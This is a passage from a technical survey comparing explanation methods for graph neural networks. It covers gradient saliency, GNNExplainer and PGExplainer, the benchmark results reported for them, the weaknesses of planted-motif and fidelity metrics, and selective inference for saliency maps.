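Using the gradient of the loss instead of the score S can change how edges rank. If S is the only output and the network turns it into a probability p, the loss for a correct positive prediction is −log p, and its gradient is −(1 − p) times the gradient of S. The minus sign reverses the ranking unless the experimenter removes it or takes absolute values, and the 2019 description of GRAD mentions neither. The factor 1 − p also shrinks every edge's score when the network is confident, so if an experimenter pools edges from many predictions, those from the most confident predictions fall towards the bottom of the ranking.

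### GNNExplainer's edge mask

Ying and colleagues reject gradients for graphs because, with discrete inputs such as edges, the gradient "can be very large but only on very small intervals". As an edge's weight falls gradually from 1 to 0, the prediction may change abruptly partway, and the gradient at 1 does not show that change.

GNNExplainer therefore looks for a small subgraph that is enough for the prediction. If Y is the predicted class and G_S the subgraph, it maximises their mutual information:

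MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G_S)

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Y) is constant because the trained network is fixed, so the best subgraph is the one that makes the prediction least uncertain. But a graph with 30 edges has about a billion possible subgraphs, too many to try each one.

GNNExplainer avoids the search by giving each edge a weight between 0 and 1. This set of weights is called a soft mask. Gradient descent adjusts it to minimise

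−log P(predicted class | masked graph) + α × (sum of the weights) + β × (entropy of the weights)

The α term penalises large explanations, and the β term pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. The edges whose weights remain high form the explanation. A similar mask can select node features. The procedure must be rerun for every prediction and needs many backward passes each time, whereas the plain gradient needs one.

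The objection to gradients has some merit, but it also applies to GNNExplainer. A GNN trained on edges that are either present or absent is never given an edge with a weight of 0.99, so training doesn't directly determine the slope there. GNNExplainer also feeds the network fractional edges and relies on the gradients to adjust them.

### Planted houses, cycles and grids

Ying and colleagues tested the method on four synthetic graphs with planted patterns, called motifs:

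- *BA-Shapes* starts with a random graph of 300 nodes in which a few nodes have many connections. The team attached 80 five-node "houses" and added some random edges. The network predicts whether a node is at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside the houses.
- *BA-Community* joins two such graphs and gives the nodes features that depend on which graph they belong to. There are eight classes.
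- *Tree-Cycles* attaches 80 six-node cycles to a binary tree.
- *Tree-Grid* attaches 3 by 3 grids to the tree instead.

A good explanation should rank the motif's edges above all others. AUC measures the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside the motif, so random scores give 0.5. The comparison also includes attention weights, although they come from a separately trained network.

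| | BA-Shapes | BA-Community | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.815 | 0.739 | 0.824 | 0.612 |
| Gradient of the loss | 0.882 | 0.750 | 0.905 | 0.667 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.925 | 0.836 | 0.948 | 0.875 |

Ying and colleagues report that GNNExplainer beats the alternatives by 17.1 percent on average and by up to 43.0 percent on Tree-Grid. Both figures can be reproduced from the table, but they include comparisons with attention, the weaker baseline. The average improvement over the gradient alone is 13.1 percent, and the largest is 31.2 percent. On BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles, the improvement over the gradient is only about 5 percent.

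The gradient did well on two of the four graphs and poorly on the grids. This assessment assumes that the network uses the whole motif, which Llorente and colleagues note an experimenter can't take for granted.

### Old and new figures in 2020

A year later, Luo and colleagues introduced PGExplainer. Its objective is essentially the same as GNNExplainer's, but it shares one small network across predictions instead of learning a separate mask for each. The network takes the representations of an edge's two nodes and computes the probability that the edge belongs to the explanation. To explain a node's class, it also takes that node's representation. The team trained the network on many predictions together, so it can explain a new one without further training. On BA-Shapes, each explanation took 11 milliseconds, compared with 651 for GNNExplainer.

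PGExplainer averaged 0.963 on BA-Shapes, 0.945 on BA-Community, 0.987 on Tree-Cycles and 0.907 on Tree-Grid over ten runs, the best result on each dataset. Sharing one network probably helps when every motif has the same shape, as in each of these graphs.

The gradient scores that Luo and colleagues report for these graphs almost certainly come from the 2019 table. All twelve numbers in that table reappear in their comparison, identical to three decimal places, but the Tree-Grid scores for attention and the gradient are swapped, giving the gradient 0.612 and attention 0.667. A rerun would be very unlikely to reproduce all twelve numbers, and the swap looks like a copying error. The two papers therefore provide only one measurement of the gradient on these graphs.

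Luo and colleagues did produce new results for classifying whole graphs. In the BA-2motifs dataset, each graph contains either a house or a five-node cycle. MUTAG is a set of 4,337 molecules, some of which cause mutations. The expected explanation is the chemical groups NO₂ and NH₂.

| | BA-2motifs | MUTAG |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.674 | 0.765 |
| Edge gradient (GRAD) | 0.717 | 0.783 |
| Node gradients averaged onto edges ("Gradient") | 0.773 | 0.653 |
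| GNNExplainer | 0.742 | 0.727 |
| PGExplainer | 0.926 | 0.873 |

On each dataset, one version of the gradient beat GNNExplainer and the other lost to it, but the winning version differed between datasets. On MUTAG, the two versions differ by 0.130. Anyone who reports a single "gradient" score for a graph therefore needs to specify the version. Luo and colleagues report that PGExplainer improved on GNNExplainer by 24.7 percent on BA-2motifs. Its improvement over the averaged node gradient, the strongest competitor on that dataset, was 19.8 percent.

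Llorente and colleagues did run the gradient and GNNExplainer themselves, but on citation networks without planted motifs, where neither method won on every measure.

### When GNNExplainer follows the gradient's sign

He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, examined what GNNExplainer's optimisation actually does. The simplest case is a linear network with one layer and two classes. If neighbour u sends the message c_u, the score with a mask is

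z = Σ_u ω_u c_u

and the gradient for each edge is c_u, whatever the mask. Suppose z is positive without a mask, so the network predicts the positive class. Leaving out the penalties, GNNExplainer minimises −log σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the probability of that class. This quantity falls as z rises, and z is largest when every positive message has a weight of 1 and every negative message a weight of 0. GNNExplainer therefore keeps exactly the edges with positive gradients.

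For messages of 3, 1 and −2, the original score is 2 and the probability is 0.88. The best mask is (1, 1, 0), which raises the score to 4 and the probability to 0.98. This mask gives the messages of 3 and 1 the same weight, although the first matters three times as much as the second according to the gradient.

The result also holds for the original objective, which rewards certainty about either class because entropy falls as z moves away from zero in either direction. The unmasked score is positive, so the positive messages together outweigh the negative ones, and keeping only the positive ones still moves z furthest from zero.

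In deeper networks, the gradient for an edge can change with the mask. He and colleagues prove that, with the other edges fixed, the best weight for an edge is 1 if its gradient stays positive for all weights between 0 and 1, and 0 if it stays negative, because the score then steadily rises or falls as the weight increases.

To test this, they compared GNNExplainer with a rule they call Positive Gradients, which gives an edge a score of 1 if its gradient is positive and 0 otherwise. In one experiment, a one-layer network classified nodes by whether they had more red or more blue neighbours. Each graph had 2,000 nodes: ten red, ten blue and the rest grey. They raised the rule's threshold slightly above zero to match GNNExplainer's size penalty, which removes the irrelevant grey neighbours. The network made no mistakes, and the average cosine similarity between GNNExplainer's masks and Positive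 Gradients was 0.998.

GNNExplainer scores both grey neighbours and neighbours of the opposing colour near zero, so a reader can't tell irrelevant evidence from contrary evidence. The edge gradient distinguishes them. He et al. recovered the contrary evidence by running GNNExplainer again for the other class. When they subtracted the second mask from the first, the result had a cosine similarity of 0.974 with the ordinary edge gradient.

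A harder test used a four-layer network with ReLUs. The network had to predict how many steps separate a node from the nearest infected one in random graphs of 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected. It again made no mistakes, but the similarity between GNNExplainer and Positive Gradients fell to 0.847. This similarity is less impressive than it seems, because neither mask has negative values. If Positive Gradients keeps 70 percent of the edges, a mask that keeps all of them has a similarity of 0.84. He and colleagues included random and full masks in the comparison, which is a necessary check.

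They trained three types of GNN, with one to five layers, on five real node classification datasets and three real graph classification datasets. In one example from Cora, the similarity was 0.957. They also varied the edge weights from 1 to 0 to see how often the gradient's sign changed. Few signs changed for node classification, but almost all did for graph classification, where the condition in the proof therefore failed. They suggest that GNNExplainer can still resemble Positive Gradients in such cases because its penalties push the weights towards 0 or 1. Some of the trained networks performed poorly, including two that classified sentences by sentiment at chance level.

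He et al. acknowledge that their theory mostly covers linear networks with two classes and treats edges one at a time. They extend part of it to ReLUs by assuming that every ReLU is active independently and with the same probability, which is unlikely to be true of a trained network.

Their analysis doesn't explain why GNNExplainer beat the gradient on the planted motifs, and they didn't repeat those tests. One possible reason is the use of AUC, which is higher when motif edges score above other edges. A mask that pushes every useful edge towards 1 may separate them better than gradients that vary widely in size within a motif. GNNExplainer also adjusts all the mask weights together, so it can respond to combinations of edges that a single gradient misses.

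### Removing an edge, or several

Even for a single edge, the gradient can differ from the effect of removing the edge, because the edge carries messages in every layer. For example, suppose two connected nodes each start with a value of 1, and each of two layers adds ω times the neighbour's value to the node's own, where ω is the edge weight. Both nodes then hold 1 + ω after one layer and (1 + ω)² after two. At ω = 1, each node's output is 4 and its gradient with respect to ω is also 4, but removing the edge lowers the output by only 3.

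He and colleagues prove that this mismatch disappears in linear networks if each layer has its own copy of the edge weight. The output in the example becomes (1 + ω₁)(1 + ω₂). Its slope with respect to either copy is 2, and removing either copy also lowers the output by 2, from 4 to 2. But removing both copies lowers it by 3 rather than 4, so effects that are correct individually need not add up. In the infection network, which is not linear, the two calculations still gave very similar scores in every layer.

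Ying and colleagues give cycles as a case where edges matter only in combination. In the smallest version, a target node T has neighbours P and Q, both of which are connected to a fourth node F. F's message reaches T by two routes, and the amount that arrives is

r = ω_TP ω_PF + ω_TQ ω_QF

With all four edges present, r = 2. Removing any one edge blocks a route and reduces r to 1. A network that recognises the cycle could compute

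S = 2.5 × ReLU(r − 1.2) − 2.5 × ReLU(r − 1.6)

which is 0 up to r = 1.2, rises to 1 at r = 1.6 and then stays there. Another network might need only one open route, with the same rise between r = 0.2 and r = 0.6. The table compares them:

| | Needs both routes | Needs either route |
|---|---|---|
| Score with all edges | 1 | 1 |
| Score with any one edge removed | 0 | 1 |
| Score with all edges removed | 0 | 0 |
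| Gradient for each edge, all weights 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient for each edge, all weights ½ | 0 | 1.25 |

The edge gradient is zero in both networks, although neither could make its prediction without these edges. Ying and colleagues warned about this situation, in which the output changes steeply over a short interval but is flat at the actual graph. Removing one edge at a time identifies the cycle in the first network but no edges in the second, because F's message can still take the other route.

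GNNExplainer doesn't necessarily do better. Common implementations start with weights that average about ½, according to He and colleagues. For the network that needs either route, r is then 0.5, which lies on the slope, so gradient descent strengthens the edges. For the network that needs both, the score and its gradient are zero there, so only the penalties act on the mask, and the size penalty shrinks all four weights. Starting with weights close to 1 would help in this case, because the size penalty would lower them only until the score began to fall.

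Removing groups of edges would reveal both patterns, but there are soon too many groups to test. A graph with 30 edges already has 435 pairs of edges. The altered graphs may also not make sense. Baldassarre and Azizpour point out that replacing one atom or bond can produce a different molecule or an impossible one, whereas changing one pixel barely affects a photograph.

Scoring whole paths partly solves the problem. For each path to the target node, He and colleagues multiply the slopes along it by the starting node's features, and their algorithm finds the highest-scoring path without listing every path. In the infection graphs, where they considered only nodes with a single shortest path from an infection, the algorithm recovered 99.07 percent of the true paths. An earlier approximate search, AMP-ave, recovered 91.12 percent in about the same time. A path score can credit several edges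 that form a chain, but it can't represent the cycle detector above, which responds only when two paths are open at once.

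## Graph networks: how gradient saliency ranks across benchmarks

Tests with planted houses, cycles and grids rely on the network recognising the whole motif. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) object in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* that a network may solve the task differently. A faithful explanation would then score poorly because it would show the method the network used instead of the planted motif.

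### A network that counts edges

Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found such a case in BA-2motifs, a dataset from the PGExplainer tests in which each graph contains a house or a five-node cycle. A house is a five-node cycle with one extra edge, so each 25-node graph has 25 edges if it contains a cycle and 26 if it contains a house. The average number of neighbours per node is therefore 2 in every cycle graph and 2.08 in every house graph, and a network can classify them all correctly by counting edges.

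The team trained three types of network, and all of them classified every graph correctly. GIN and GC are ordinary GNNs with trained layers. GESN leaves its message-passing weights at their random starting values. The team then explained the predictions with integrated gradients and compared the scores with two answer keys. One consists of the nodes in the planted motif. The other consists of the nodes with more than three edges, which push the average up. The table shows the AUC, for which random scores give about 0.5:

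| | GESN | GIN | GC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key: planted motif | 0.776 | 1.000 | 0.893 |
| Answer key: nodes with more than three edges | 1.000 | 0.412 | 0.958 |

Both rows describe the same explanations. With only the motif as the answer key, integrated gradients seems to work poorly on GESN, although its scores match the other key perfectly. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN learned to use the number of edges and GIN learned to use the motif.

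Their reasoning is partly circular, because they use explanation methods to find out what the networks learned, and those methods don't always agree. On a similar dataset with planted grids, integrated gradients fits the edge-counting key better for GIN (1.000 against 0.863), while CAM, which scores each node by its contribution to the logit, fits the motif better (0.954 against 0.822). A more direct test would be to add an edge somewhere else in a cycle graph and see whether the network predicts "house".

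The study didn't include the plain gradient, but the problem also affects the gradient's earlier scores on BA-2motifs. Those scores measure the quality of the explanations only if the network being explained used the motif to make its predictions.

A network may also need only part of the motif, such as the triangle that forms a house's roof. An explanation that highlights only the roof could then be correct and still lose points for leaving out the walls. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) identifies common pitfalls in how researchers generate synthetic data, score explanations and present them. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds that a weak network may have learned an entirely different rule, and that in some datasets even a random node or edge recovers the planted answer.

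Planted motifs still have some value as an answer key. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) compared scores based on them with scores for necessity and sufficiency, which need no answer key. The two kinds of score ranked explanation methods in much the same order on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a set of molecules. This is reassuring for those three datasets, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut like the one in BA-2motifs.

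Besides random scores, *GInX-Eval* (2023) tests a control called Truth, which highlights the planted evidence, and one called Inverse, which highlights everything else. If Truth does no better than random on a test of the network's behaviour, the network probably doesn't rely on the planted evidence, or the test can't detect that it does.

### Removing the explanation, or keeping nothing else

Most real graphs have no planted evidence, so researchers usually alter the graph and watch the prediction. They use two scores, which correspond to comprehensiveness and sufficiency in text:

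- The *removal drop* (often written Fid⁺) is the fall in the predicted class's probability after deleting the highlighted edges. Higher is better.
- The *keep-only drop* (Fid⁻) is the fall after deleting everything except the highlighted edges. Lower is better.

*GraphFramEx* (2022), a framework for evaluating explanations of node classifications, combines them into a characterization score. If a is the removal drop and b is 1 minus the keep-only drop, the score is their harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b). Suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.90 to its prediction:

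| | Probability without the highlighted edges | Probability with only those edges | Removal drop | Keep-only drop | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Random edges | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| One of two interchangeable motifs | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The last row shows a weakness of this score. The highlighted motif is enough for the prediction by itself, but a second copy elsewhere in the graph keeps the probability high when the first is removed. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers, so the explanation scores barely better than random edges. The combined score therefore mostly measures necessity whenever removing the highlighted edges lowers the probability only slightly.

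Both drops also have the main problem of deletion tests on images, since a graph with only a tenth of its edges left may be unlike anything in the training data.

### What the benchmarks of 2021 to 2023 found

The early results conflict. *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) compared nine methods, some of them random, on nine real datasets, keeping the top 25 percent of edges or node features. He and colleagues describe its results as alarming because, on some datasets, the explanation methods struggled to be more faithful than randomly chosen edges. But they also cite *GraphFramEx* as evidence that saliency maps are a consistently strong baseline and often beat more sophisticated methods.

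*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* tested eight methods and found that they failed on graphs with large planted explanations. In a 2023 study, Llorente and colleagues found that no method was best overall.

*BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022) tested nine methods on four types of GNN. The gradient scored far below GNNExplainer in some cases and far above it in others. The four types differ in how they combine information from neighbouring nodes. GCN uses weights that depend on how many neighbours each node has, GAT learns the weights through attention, GIN sums the neighbours' features, and APPNP makes a prediction for each node and then spreads the predictions along the edges.

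For citation networks, they used a measure called RDT-fidelity. It blends the real features X with random values Z drawn from the data, using the explanation M as the mixing proportion:

Y = M × X + (1 − M) × Z

RDT-fidelity is the share of such blends for which the network's prediction stays the same. The control is an empty explanation, which replaces every feature with a random value. These are the results for GCN:

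| | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zorro | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Plain gradient | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Empty explanation | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Zorro's lead is unsurprising because it chooses its explanations by maximising RDT-fidelity. The gradient scored no more than 0.02 above the empty explanation for any network or dataset, and gradient times input matched the gradient to two decimal places in all twelve comparisons.

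Such an exact match suggests a problem with scale. If a feature's score is 0.01, the blend contains 1 percent of its real value and 99 percent noise, even if that feature ranks first. GNNExplainer's mask always lies between 0 and 1, but gradients have no fixed scale and may have been tiny. Multiplying them all by 100 would leave the ranking unchanged but might give a very different result. These figures are therefore weak evidence that the gradient ranks features badly.

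Film reviews gave the opposite result. Rathee and colleagues turned each review into a graph with words as nodes and edges between words that appear close together. They removed the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the words, or kept only those, and averaged the drops:

| | GCN | GAT | GIN | APPNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal drop, gradient | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Removal drop, GNNExplainer | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
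| Keep-only drop, gradient | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Keep-only drop, GNNExplainer | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

The gradient did clearly better on three networks and practically tied on GIN. The test uses only the ranking of the scores, so their scale can't affect the result. Rathee and colleagues point out that GNNExplainer learns its edge and feature masks together, so using only the structural part may put it at a disadvantage. They also had to convert its edge scores into word scores. The comparison has no random control, but removing GNNExplainer's top words from the GCN graphs had no harmful effect, so randomly chosen words could hardly have done worse.

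### Decoy edges

A further experiment in *BAGEL* comes closer to a planted shortcut. Rathee and colleagues took papers that a network had misclassified and linked each one to ten training papers from the correct class. After retraining, the network classified most of them correctly, which is good evidence that it used the new links. The explanation should then rank these ten decoys highly. The table shows their share among the top 20 nodes, which can't exceed 0.50:

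| | Cora, GCN | Cora, GAT | CiteSeer, GCN | CiteSeer, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Plain gradient | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Share of decoys among nearly all nodes in reach | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The benchmark has no random control here either, but the last row approximates one. It comes from a variant of the test in which GNNExplainer's explanations included almost every node that could affect the prediction, so it is roughly what 20 random nodes would score. The gradient found decoys at two to three times that rate in three of the four columns, but did worse than chance for GCN on CiteSeer.

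GNNExplainer's better result is consistent with what the gradient measures. In the single-layer network from the previous section, all neighbours of a node had the same feature gradient, whatever their message, so a decoy that supplies the decisive message won't necessarily stand out in a map of these gradients. The edge gradient would be a fairer comparison because it includes the message itself, but the benchmark didn't test it.

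### Gradient saliency against random edges in 2026

*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) presents a benchmark of graph models. The benchmark can't rank explanation methods because gradient saliency is the only one it includes, but it compares the gradient with a random control on eight models and ten datasets.

For node classification, they added the sizes of the feature gradients at an edge's two ends to get the edge's score. They then masked the top 10 percent of edges within two steps of the node and computed the characterization score. GFT, in the table below, is a model pretrained on graphs from many fields. The Amazon dataset is a network of products with ratings, and WikiCS comes from Wikipedia. All numbers are multiplied by 100:

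| | Removal drop, gradient | Removal drop, random | Keep-only drop, gradient | Keep-only drop, random | Combined score, gradient | Combined score, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT, Cora | 11.0 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 12.9 | 16.2 | 5.0 |
| GAT, PubMed | 18.8 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 17.0 | 21.6 | 3.2 |
| GAT, Amazon ratings | 1.9 | 1.1 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| GFT, PubMed | 31.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 23.5 | 43.2 | 3.1 |
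| GFT, WikiCS | 58.3 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 24.6 | 66.8 | 3.2 |

Averaged over the eight node datasets, the gradient's lead over random edges was 31.3 points for GFT, 27.2 for GraphSAGE, 24.3 for GIT and at most 14 for each of the other five models. These leads support the favourable view of saliency in *GraphFramEx* more than the pessimistic one, though for some pairs of model and dataset, such as GAT with Amazon ratings, the lead is smaller than its variation between runs.

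Guo and colleagues interpret the differences between models as differences in how faithful their explanations are. The numbers don't fully support this, because a model that draws on many interchangeable neighbours will have a small removal drop even if the map ranks its inputs perfectly. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) warns that scores based on logits are unreliable for comparing models, because the models' outputs have different scales. Probabilities share a scale from 0 to 1, but some models are still much more confident than others.

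### Toxic molecules and HIV

For molecules, Guo and colleagues removed the fifth of the atoms with the largest gradients. Tox21 contains compounds tested for toxicity, and the HIV dataset contains compounds tested for their ability to inhibit the virus. The table shows the gradient's lead over random atoms in the combined score, again multiplied by 100, with the standard deviation over five runs:

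| | Tox21 | HIV |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 59.9 ± 7.2 | 2.6 ± 1.0 |
| GAT | 48.5 ± 8.6 | 9.7 ± 9.0 |
| GraphSAGE | 57.0 ± 11.5 | 2.4 ± 2.1 |
| BGRL | 37.4 ± 6.9 | 33.9 ± 5.7 |
| GraphMAE | 41.0 ± 9.7 | 33.7 ± 3.3 |
| UniGraph2 | 30.9 ± 8.0 | 2.7 ± 1.1 |
| GFT | 45.4 ± 16.9 | 16.1 ± 19.2 |
| GIT | 54.7 ± 6.9 | 4.9 ± 1.7 |

The gap between Tox21 and HIV is widest for the first three models, which had no pretraining. Their maps beat random atoms by about 50 to 60 points on Tox21 but by less than 10 on HIV. The maps from BGRL and GraphMAE, which were pretrained on unlabelled graphs, still beat random atoms by about 34 points on HIV, so it must be possible to explain predictions on the HIV molecules with gradients.

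Guo and colleagues don't say why, but their rule for choosing test molecules may be the reason. They explain the active molecules that the model classified correctly. If there are fewer than ten of these, they use all the active molecules, including those the model classified as inactive. Active compounds are rare in the HIV data, so a model may recognise very few of them.

In that case, the explanations being tested are for confident predictions of "inactive". Removing atoms from a molecule may do little to make it look active, so the removal drop would be tiny whichever atoms were chosen. With a removal drop of 0.01, the combined score is only about 0.02 even if the keep-only drop is zero, so a method could hardly score better than a random choice of atoms. The large variation for GFT would also make sense if some of its runs recognised ten active molecules and others didn't. Checking this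 would require knowing how often each model fell back on the second rule.

Results from Tolokers, a network of crowd workers in which the task is to predict who was banned, only partly fit this explanation. GraphMAE's accuracy was 78.16 percent in every run, which suggests that it assigned everyone to the larger class, and its map beat random edges by only 1.2 points. GFT had almost the same accuracy, but its map beat random edges by 30.2 points. GFT's probabilities evidently depended on the edges even though its predicted classes hardly varied.

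### Why the rankings disagree

The choice of task and metric can reverse the ranking of two methods, so citing only one test can make either look better. In *BAGEL*, GNNExplainer beat the gradient on citation networks and lost to it on film reviews, but the two tests also differed in what they altered (features or words) and in whether the size of the importance scores mattered.

GFT's lead over random edges also depends on the share of edges removed. When Guo and colleagues raised that share from 5 to 20 percent on Cora, the lead grew from 20.3 to 40.5 points. On WikiCS, the lead fell from 63.7 points at 10 percent to 55.7 at 50 percent.

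Results also depend on the type of network. In a comparison cited by He and colleagues, explanation methods did much worse on GINs than on other common GNNs. On the film reviews, however, GNNExplainer did best on GIN and the gradient did best on GCN, so how hard a network is to explain can depend on the method.

Finally, papers may use "saliency" for different calculations. Guo and colleagues score edges by adding up node gradients, so their results provide little evidence for or against the edge gradient.

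Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, tried to reduce this confusion by benchmarking eight explanation methods on ten tasks, including regression and link classification. The benchmark produced about two million explanations, and no method was best at everything. Their measure of faithfulness, *pertinence*, includes the random control. The software removes edges in the order the explanation ranks them until the predicted class changes. It then calculates the share of steps at which the model's output was lower than with a random order, and averages this share over many random orders. If the class changes after four removals and the output was lower at three of them, the score against that random order is 0.75.

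Several widely used methods had high stability but very low pertinence. The stability score measures whether a method gives the same explanation when run twice on the same input. Plain gradient saliency is deterministic, so it should get a perfect score whatever its maps look like. Pertinence is more informative, but it measures only how often an explanation beats a random order, not by how much.

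### Significance tests

A random control shows how a method performs on average. To judge a single map, a researcher might instead use a simple significance test of the hypothesis that the highlighted nodes have the same average feature value as the rest of the graph. A small p-value would mean that a difference as large as the observed one would rarely arise by chance.

Testing whether the highlighted nodes differ from the rest can give a false positive, because the map was computed from the same data. Suppose a graph has 100 nodes whose only feature is random noise from a standard normal distribution, and the network's output is half the sum of the squared features. The gradient for each node then equals the node's own value, so a signed gradient map that highlights ten nodes picks the ten largest values. These average about 1.7, and the other 90 average about −0.2. In an ordinary test,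 the difference is nearly six standard errors and overwhelmingly significant, even though all the values come from the same distribution.

*Selective inference* is a set of statistical methods for this problem. It compares the observed difference only with differences from datasets that would have led to the same selection. When the features are pure noise, the resulting p-value is small no more often than it should be.

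A small p-value from the corrected test is evidence that the highlighted nodes differ from the others, but not that the network needs them or that the map ranks them correctly. A method that ignored the network and always highlighted the nodes with the largest features could get equally small p-values on a graph where some nodes really have larger features.
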